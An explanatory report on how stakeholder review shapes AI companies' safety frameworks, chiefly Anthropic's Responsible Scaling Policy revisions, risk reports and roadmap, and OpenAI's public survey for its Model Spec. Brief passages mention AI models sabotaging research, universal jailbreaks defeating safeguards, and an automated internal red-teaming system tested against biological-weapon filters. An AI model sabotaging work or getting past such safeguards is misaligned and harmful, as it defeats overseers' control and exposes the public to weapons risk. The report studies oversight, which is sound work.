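# How periodic stakeholder review changes AI development plans and safety decisions

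## What gets reviewed, who reviews it and what counts as a change

Periodic stakeholder review means reopening an AI company's safety plans and rules, at intervals or after some event, for comment from people who did not write them. A stakeholder is anyone who is affected by the company's AI decisions or whose job is to check them, such as users, the public, staff, outside evaluators, shareholders and regulators. The big AI developers now publish a lot for stakeholders to read, but it is harder to find out whether that reading affects what the companies train and release.

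### Four kinds of document

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. It describes these frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework.

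A framework works through *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or halt. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to give people with, say, an undergraduate science degree significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches another threshold, for AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. Thresholds affect the largest decisions a developer makes: whether to continue training a model, let its own staff use it, or release it.

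A *safety roadmap* lists safety goals with dates and affects how staff and money are allocated. As of October 19, Anthropic's online roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) set a target of January 1, 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and July 1, 2027 for a long list of security improvements. Anthropic describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments", and promises to grade itself on them openly.

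A *risk report* is a company's written case about how much danger its current models pose, with the evidence. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and must explain each time whether, and why, it thinks the benefits of continuing development and deployment justify the risks. A report covers models already in public use on some date in the 30 days before publication, along with certain internal ones, so outsiders often read the full case for a model after its release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on the review that precedes internal use.

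*Behaviour rules*, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, set out how a company's models should respond. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides its rules into hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and defaults, which they can. For example, a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the request outranks a low-level default against abuse, but it should refuse a request for help with a bomb.

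### Being heard, getting an answer, stopping something

Many kinds of people comment on these documents, and they differ widely in what they can do about a bad answer. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the classic treatment of that difference, and comes from city planning. It examines how American officials had involved poor residents in federal urban programmes, and ranks the methods on eight rungs by how much power residents had over the result. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, where officials set out to educate or cure the participants. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because residents may listen, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents bargain or hold the votes only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

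Two cases that Arnstein places on the same rung of her ladder, consultation, ended very differently. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials drafted a grant proposal without the residents, then faced an angry crowd of 300 and called for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions. Denver's residents changed the plan without having a veto, so a place on the ladder measures power but does not reliably predict the outcome.

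Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was crude, writing that there might really be 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. It also fits AI companies imperfectly, because a professional evaluator or a shareholder is hardly a "have-not". And it has no rung for people who cannot decide but must be given a reasoned reply by the decision-maker. That position matters at AI companies, where many reviewers are experts but few have a vote. A coarser scale is more useful here, one that distinguishes people who can only expect a hearing, people entitled to an answer, and people who can stop something.

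Under the policy that Anthropic put into force in July 2026, the powers fall out roughly like this:

| Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Redacted risk reports and roadmap | Comment |
| Staff | The full roadmap; at least 200 employees also get the unredacted risk report | Give feedback; report a breach of the policy, which the company must investigate |
| External reviewers | The risk report, minus only what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold | Publish disagreements and recommendations |
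| Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board | Risk reports, internal feedback and regular briefings | Require an external review; approve or reject the choice of reviewer; in some cases refuse a risk report |
| Board | Risk reports and internal feedback | Approve or reject changes to the policy; in some cases refuse a risk report |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | Everything above | Approve risk reports and decide on development and deployment |

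The board and the trust must both approve the report when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. In other cases, they learn of the decision after the two executives have made it.

Embedded evaluators, a newer group, are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that legislation should provide for them. Regulators differ from other reviewers because their powers come from statute, and a company cannot revise those powers.

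### From a comment to a changed practice

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework included a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Some readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is easier, since twice the research effort need not yield twice the progress. On April 2, version 3.1 clarified that the threshold meant the rate of improvement, according to the change notes (Anthropic, 2026).

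A comment like that matters only if someone makes it, someone with standing turns it into a proposal, someone accepts the proposal, the text changes, and people or models then act differently. It can fail at any of these steps.

Some stakeholders never raise an issue because they do not know what is possible. Surveys of poor mothers in the 1960s repeatedly found that they wanted playgrounds. Arnstein wrote that most of these mothers did not know their options, and might have ranked free health insurance higher if anyone had mentioned it. Other stakeholders are consulted after the main decision has been made. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on 56 publications about participatory AI design and interviews with 12 people who wrote them. It reports that in some public-sector projects, legislation had already mandated an AI tool, so stakeholders could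 discuss how to deploy it but not whether to.

An outsider's suggestion also depends on someone inside the company proposing it as a change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, while at OpenAI any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec.

Anthropic's board then decides on changes to the framework, after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, a group drawn from several departments approves the final update. A change log lists the changes that were adopted, so it doesn't show comments rejected at this stage.

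Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old roadmap entries, contains a goal on keeping the public constitution up to date. Until July 2026, the company planned to publish a new version within 90 days of a relevant internal update. It then "clarified" the goal so that the 90 days run from the deployment of a model trained on the updated constitution. That may be a sensible rule, but it means the 90 days start later.

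The last step, from revised text to changed model behaviour, is the hardest to see from outside. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that those models do not yet fully follow it. Training may lag behind the text, teach behaviour that conflicts with it, or miss situations that only appear at scale. New wording therefore shows what OpenAI intends, and somebody has to test the model to find out whether its behaviour has changed.

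The readers' comment on Anthropic's threshold led to one of the two clarifications in version 3.1. Anthropic judged that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. The other clarification said that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit. On November 30, the company announced a delay of release rather than development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company might extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The delay is poor evidence that the comment had any effect, because by its own account Anthropic was already free to pause before the edit.

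A company can also change its practice without publishing a new commitment. In March 2026 Anthropic finished an internal study of how its policies on keeping customer data affect safety. It had promised that it would then either set a public goal or announce that it would not set one. In May it announced that it would not, but said it was undertaking a major project on data retention.

### Substantive and ceremonial reviews

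A review is *substantive* if it changes a decision, commitment or practice that would otherwise have stood. It is *ceremonial* if the company carries it out and reports on it but makes the same decisions it would have made without it. Denver's consultation was substantive, while New Haven's show of hands was ceremonial, although the suspicion it aroused helped push residents to demand control of the programme. The test is harder to apply to AI companies because outsiders seldom know what a company would have done without the review.

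A review can be useful even if it changes nothing. Anthropic checked a sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and the company stopped running it routinely. The training data didn't change, but Anthropic needed the check to learn that existing reviews had missed nothing it could detect in the sample. A review can also affect work before it takes place. Anthropic describes its roadmap as a "forcing function", and if staff finish a piece of work because the deadline is public, comparing plans before and after the review won't show that effect.

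About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the main procedures in its framework. The assessor does not evaluate outcomes, so a company could pass even if every review that year was purely ceremonial.

### Calendars and triggers

A *scheduled review* happens on a set date or at a fixed interval. A *triggered review* follows an event, such as an incident or a model crossing a capability threshold. Anthropic uses both. Between its regular risk reports, it must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed. It must also produce one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

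When reviews follow a calendar, nobody has to admit that something is wrong before one can start. But developers don't time new models to the review dates, and a lot can happen in six months. Shorter intervals can lead to rushed work. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of capability tests three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing them.

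Reviews triggered by events keep up with developments better than scheduled ones, but someone has to decide that the triggering event has happened, and that is usually the company. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The company decides whether the model qualifies. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are heavy enough. The trust can also ask for a review when neither condition is met, so at least one trigger does not depend on the company's judgment. OpenAI revises the Model Spec mostly in response to public complaints, problems that surface in testing, changes in its other policies and new products.

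### Five questions to put to a review

Five features seem like they should affect whether a review is substantive, but these are hypotheses, and counterexamples are easy to find. A review could have all five and change nothing because the plan was sound, and Denver's residents changed a plan they had no power to block.

1. Does the review come before the decision? In Anthropic's ordinary procedure the two executives approve a risk report and then share it with the board and the trust. An external reviewer, if there is one, receives it within a week of that and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says that it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's. If timing matters, late reviews should affect the next model more than the current one.

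2. Do the reviewers see the evidence? At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, residents asked why a white district was to get four playgrounds and a black one two. An official answered with a long technical account of land costs, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers in the room could see that fairer options existed. A member of the public with a redacted risk report may be in much the same position as those residents.

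3. Are they independent? Anthropic rules out external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. It still selects them, subject to the trust's approval. Delgado and colleagues found that the people who ran participation projects often, if not always, decided who counted as a stakeholder in the first place.

4. Can anyone act on the finding? An external reviewer can publish an objection but cannot hold back a model. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees flexibility as the framework's basic design principle, and the more flexible the rules, the more depends on who is entitled to apply them.

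5. Must the company answer in public and follow up? Anthropic's rules on external review provide for a published critique but set no date for a reply. Its roadmap log comes closer. In May 2026 the company moved a deadline for research into extreme security measures from May 15 to September 30, explaining that it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. In October it reported that it had built the prototype and had given little attention to the physical security controls in the original plan. An outsider can check that against the goal as first written.

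## How a company's safety framework is revised from version to version

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and published notes on the changes. Readers can use the notes to examine each revision, asking who wanted it and whether the company ended up promising more or less.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a change log. It does not have to show outsiders a draft, so public criticism may only arrive in time for the next version. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps propose changes, also interprets the policy and receives reports that colleagues have broken it, and is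 therefore the person most likely to notice that a rule is unworkable.

The change notes usually give a reason for a revision but rarely identify anyone who asked for it. They credit outside readers once, for version 3.1. In April 2026, Anthropic's policy page had redlines, which are marked-up comparisons with the previous text, for versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Readers had to compare the old and new documents themselves to see exactly what the two biggest rewrites had removed.

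The last column of this table is a reading of the texts, since Anthropic does not sort its changes this way.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | Set the original commitments |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer testing interval, fewer fixed testing rules, new threshold for AI research | Loosened on testing, tightened on scope |
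| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two; a promise about future tests dropped | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More kinds of insider left out of the security standard | Loosened |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; risk reports and roadmap introduced | Loosened on training and release, tightened on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | AI research threshold and freedom to pause spelled out | Mostly clarified |
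| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Trust gains powers over external review | Tightened |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Mixed |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed; fewer staff see full risk reports; redactions must be disclosed | Mostly loosened |

### The first year and the 2024 self-review

The Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite had also helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, together with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The employee recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safety. If, under a company's own policy, a model counts as unsafe to train without certain protections, the company has a strong reason to build them.

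Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety framework relied on exact rules. It required the company to test its models every three months and devote 1% of compute to elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. It also required a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous level.

A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with these commitments and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In the same round, staff had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, although on one reading they had to amend the policy first. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer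 and relied on rough predictions because their methods could not support confident ones.

Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. It dealt with three by changing the policy. Version 2.0 doubled the interval to six months, cleared up the ambiguity about updating tasks, and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. The company promised to change what its staff did only for the fourth, the missing elicitation techniques, by tracking the gaps systematically.

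The review changed the rules for later tests, but mostly moved them toward existing practice. Anthropic had a better reason to double the testing interval than a three-day overrun. It explained in the change log that the three-month cycle had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The new rule called for a full assessment after six months of improvements to a trained model, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms.

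The changes in Version 2.0 went well beyond the four shortfalls. Under Version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompted only more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for those safeguards. Anthropic also dropped the requirement that the board approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often.

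Other changes increased the company's obligations. It added the threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. It also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, whereas before it could rely on preset tests. It promised to seek internal critique and outside expert advice on its assessments. Throughout these changes, it kept its central commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

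### Two small revisions in 2025

Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into one level for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

The same revision dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic now considered this needlessly complex, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise was stricter in one respect, because it required tests to exist before the models that needed them. Anthropic announced the new promise in the short summary on its website without mentioning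 the old one.

Version 2.2 followed six weeks later and narrowed Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a graded set of safeguards. The standard already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The new version excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic made the change in a footnote and called it minor.

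Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger behind the standard came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all the safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so the company thought they added little to the risk. For its AI research threshold, it saw the danger as sabotage by the AI itself, which generally requires no theft. But one employee who leaked the weights could also give a great many people an unguarded model, so the weapons argument holds only if such a leak is very unlikely. The revision loosened the standard, and the change notes mention no outside comment that prompted it.

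### Version 3.0

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble applying its own thresholds. On February 10 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, but admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement, it rewrote the whole policy and required regular risk reports.

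The largest change was to the central commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment applied whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to following those recommendations if other companies do not.

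Anthropic justifies this by describing a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A table in the policy lists Anthropic's own plans alongside its recommendations for the industry, and the two differ more as the danger grows. For AI that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation itself. For AI that automates research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using or stealing its models won't make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to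 cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, which will probably require controls that bind the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to do security research, keep full records of AI development, develop better attacks on its own safeguards, and produce risk reports with outside review. It broadly expects to lead the industry, but does not guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

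Some commitments to delay survived, with conditions. Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though the duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if necessary to match its competitors when there is strong evidence that all those with such models have contained the risk. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

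The company also stopped specifying exact controls for future models in advance because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make. This leaves open who judges the argument, and Anthropic writes that the best solution would probably be for third parties to do so across the industry.

In return for the looser limits, the public gets more information. Besides forward-looking material, the regular risk reports must cover important changes to Anthropic's safeguards since the last report, decisions to use risky new models internally between reports, and any roadmap goals the company missed. Anthropic must also maintain any safeguard described in a report or disclose noteworthy departures from it. Its August 2026 risk report also has a section on changes to the policy itself, including the two redefined thresholds.

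### Were the old commitments promises?

Zvi accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on. He thinks the new policy leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases", because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He has some sympathy for the claim that nobody can list every red line in advance, but takes it as a bad sign when a company cannot name any. He does not dismiss the whole document, and writes that the soft commitments that seem to matter most are the risk reports, the roadmap, and the points at which executives, the board and the trust can veto big advances in capability.

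In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite takes significant responsibility for it and describes pushing for the change for about a year. The main impetus that can be traced therefore came from inside the company. The employee welcomes the roadmap, the risk reports, the move toward external review and the end of some old requirements that seemed to be distorting safety work. The employee also concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

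The wording of the old policy supports Zvi on this point. Anthropic used the word "commitment" in the most prominent places it had, in both 2024 and 2025, so readers could reasonably take it literally. What the company gave up is less clear. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That is a good argument if competitive pressure would have led Anthropic to break its promise to pause. But if it would have paused, dropping the promise removed a real protection. Anthropic says it had not faced that choice, so there is no record of which it would have done.

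GovAI's verdict is mixed. It values the roadmap and the risk reports for their transparency, but points out that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequately replacing them. GovAI thinks that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how those companies respond.

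Anthropic says its earlier policy forced departments to work together on its ASL-3 protections, and it hopes the roadmap's published goals will have the same effect. But the earlier policy made permission to train and deploy depend on those protections. If Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, it has to explain itself publicly and can continue training and deploying.

### How the roadmap goals turned out

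The first goals date from February 19, 2026, and Anthropic stated how confident it was of meeting several of them. It was highly confident that by April 1 it would start one to three ambitious security research projects and finish the internal study of data retention. Anthropic marked both goals as complete on April 2. It replaced the first, which had only required it to start projects, with deadlines for two specific ones. One was a small mock-up of the company's workflows under extreme security. The other was a prototype for proving that an output came from a particular set of model weights, which would expose an attacker who had tampered with the model.

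When Anthropic postponed the mock-up in May, it said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two, but it kept the goal to find out. By October it had built the prototype and studied which systems would take longest to change, and it was planning to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. Keeping the public goal seems to have changed the company's plans, though the log does not show whether staff would have continued the work anyway.

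Anthropic finished the other prototype on time. While building it, the company began signing all internal traffic of tokens, the units of text that models read and write. The signing has already caught one rare, harmless fault.

Another goal was to build an internal method of breaking Anthropic's safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses in them. Anthropic was only moderately confident about this goal, but met it in October, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with the bounty entries on eight questions, testing each against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

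This is about as good as self-grading gets, because Anthropic had described the test in February and later published a score that outsiders can compare with that description. Still, Anthropic wrote, ran and graded the test itself. The official criterion, whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate", is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic had not yet published the detailed write-up in October.

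The alignment goal, due on October 1, covered several promises about keeping Claude's training and behaviour in line with the constitution. On October 19 Anthropic reported that it had kept most of them, but had not challenged its own arguments that its models are aligned as extensively as it had intended. It then retired the goal while it considered which goals would work best. The promise to keep the public constitution up to date remains. As of October 19, alignment was the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own.

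Anthropic declared its goal of publishing proposals for policymakers complete on July 8, a week after the target date, and did not replace it until October 19. The replacements are a proposal on embedded evaluators, due on December 15, and a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due on January 15, 2027. For the second, the company may instead publish an explanation of why it decided against a proposal.

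Anthropic has logged every change to the roadmap, down to a mistyped deadline, and it added security goals in October as it began to build more of its own data centres. It has met most of the goals that have come due. But Anthropic also chooses the goals, and the retired alignment goal shows that it can remove an area from the schedule without anyone outside the company having a say.

### Four more versions in four months

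Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it edited the AI research threshold because readers had interpreted it in two ways. On its website, Anthropic called this one of two minor updates, but in the policy's change log it lists three revisions, the third of which covers how it uses internal feedback on risk reports. It also acknowledges in the log that the threshold edit involved "some substantive changes" to match what it had meant.

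Version 3.2 gave the trust a say over external review. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger Anthropic had in mind. The roadmap still contains a description that predates this change, of models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The policy's threshold is now a model that can substitute for one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to such weapons, and damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. The new threshold requires less damage but more help from the model, so the change does not clearly tighten or loosen the policy.

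Version 3.4 revisited the AI research threshold, which is reached if AI replaces all of Anthropic's researchers or if the rate of AI progress doubles. To illustrate the doubling, the company describes a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress would have doubled if that gain came in a single year. The new rate must be double both the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research and the rate the company would otherwise expect. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible and that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

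In July Anthropic addressed a case that this left unclear, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. If a chip shortage, for example, would have halved the rate of AI progress but AI tools keep it steady, progress is twice as fast as it would be without them. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because the trend might just continue at the same speed, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is coherent, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach. The company attributes the change to issues that had "come up in discussion", without saying who raised them, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

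Most of the other changes in version 3.4 loosened Anthropic's reporting obligations. Previously, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the complete risk report. Now Anthropic must give it to at least 200 people, and other staff get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the need to contain very sensitive information. Reports may now describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, to avoid last-minute additions. Anthropic also confirmed that it could divide an external review among several reviewers, as long as every part had at least one reviewer. The new version does add a requirement to disclose every redaction in the public report, which Anthropic had already done in its previous report.

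In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the redefined threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). An earlier amendment had warned only that it might do so imminently. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the declaration, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the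 company's research.

Anthropic had thought automated research was plausible as soon as early 2027, and expected to have achieved most of the safety goals in its roadmap by then. When it announced in November that it had met the threshold, its goals for comprehensive records of AI development and for automated investigation of attacks were not due until January 1, and its many security improvements were not due until July.

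Under the pre-2026 policy, a model that crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready would have triggered Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold does not by itself require a delay, but Anthropic would have to delay if it also had clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors had contained the risk. Those provisions apply to a highly capable model, and it isn't clear whether a decision based on expected models would trigger them.

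Eadicicco reported that Anthropic announced a release pause on November 30 to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Amodei described the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, but the page still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy.

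## How input from users and the public becomes a rule for model behaviour

Anthropic credited outside readers once in nine versions of its safety framework. Behaviour rules are easier for the public to comment on, since anyone who has used a chatbot can have an opinion about how it should answer. Few AI companies use public opinion to draft these rules, but OpenAI has done so, and in August 2025 it described how it had asked about 1,000 people for their views, drafted rules from them and rejected some of their requests.

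### Whom companies usually consult

Governments, international bodies and civil society groups often urge AI developers to involve stakeholders. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares this advice with commercial practice. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, leaving out guidance by private companies because of possible conflicts of interest. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, who answered most questions about one system they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

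Of the 29 organisations, 26 saw stakeholder involvement as a way to redistribute decision-making power, and the same number saw it as a way to understand the setting in which a system would operate. Twenty-two expected it to help developers anticipate risks. Fewer mentioned public understanding and trust (16) or public scrutiny (15).

The practitioners mostly had customers in mind. Asked why they involved stakeholders, 58% chose understanding customers' needs and 41% a better fit with their expectations. Only 11% chose giving agency to the people a system affects. The 28% who chose legal requirements ranked them as their second most important reason.

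Kallina and colleagues found that practitioners involved typical users in 58% of cases. Although 28% of respondents thought their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Some 32% thought their system affected people who do not use it, but 11% had involved such people. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it.

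Most outside involvement came late, in prototype and usability tests, when a company can still change the interface but has already decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or the people it affected. Nearly all said that their own management or a customer's had set the objectives.

Eight of the ten interviewees said that their company's commercial interests could conflict with what stakeholders might tell it. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only about bad press. This person also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Seven reported that findings could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. For nearly half, the main difficulty was persuading others to act on the consultation afterwards.

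Most respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and the sample was predominantly male and UK-based. Respondents worked in many industries, so the percentages describe ordinary AI development better than work at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement and probably attracted people who favour it, so other developers may involve stakeholders even less.

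In 2021, Delgado and colleagues reviewed 56 research papers and found a related problem among people who were trying hard to share power. The people who ran the projects usually decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each one played and whether the group had to reach a consensus. They also used stand-ins for stakeholders because they were short of time and money. One educational project asked educators to imagine that they were children. In another project, a participant trained a model of their preferences, which would then vote on resource allocation in their place for an unspecified period, even if they changed their mind.

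Delgado and colleagues also describe the objection that when polling is used as a form of participation, people state their preferences but researchers still decide what those preferences mean for the design. OpenAI's survey is open to the same objection, and it also used a stand-in.

### What OpenAI asked 1,000 people

OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, who reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Early results informed some changes in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The company acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

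OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the next exercise, for which the company again recruited about 1,000 people. They lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. All had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

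This time OpenAI asked participants to react to specific cases rather than review rules, because it thought it would learn more that way than by asking them to read the whole Spec. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, with four possible responses to each. Three of the responses reflected different realistic views of how best to answer, and GPT-4o, then an established OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four and gave their reasons.

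Participants then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published a cleaned version of this material in *CoVal*, with 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. On average, about 17 people gave input on each prompt.

In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the legal penalties and avoid repeating the stereotype. They also rated positively both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone, which are hard to do together.

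OpenAI built the survey prompts around 12 parts of the February 2025 Spec that seemed to involve subjective values, including fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. These did not include the chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree, so OpenAI did not directly ask participants who should have final authority over the model.

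### What 80% agreement means

To compare people's preferences with the Spec, OpenAI had a model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, read the Spec and rank the same four responses to each prompt according to it. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average.

OpenAI gives no formula for this figure, but a common way to compare two rankings is to count the pairs they put in the same order. Suppose a participant ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the ranker orders them A, C, B, D. Four responses make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The two rankings differ only on BC, so they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, so the baseline for comparison is 50%.

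A score like this doesn't measure how much the disagreement matters. If the ranker had chosen B, A, C, D instead, the agreement would still be 83%, but the ranker and the participant would have picked different best answers. Users usually see only one answer, so a disagreement about the top two matters much more than one about the middle two.

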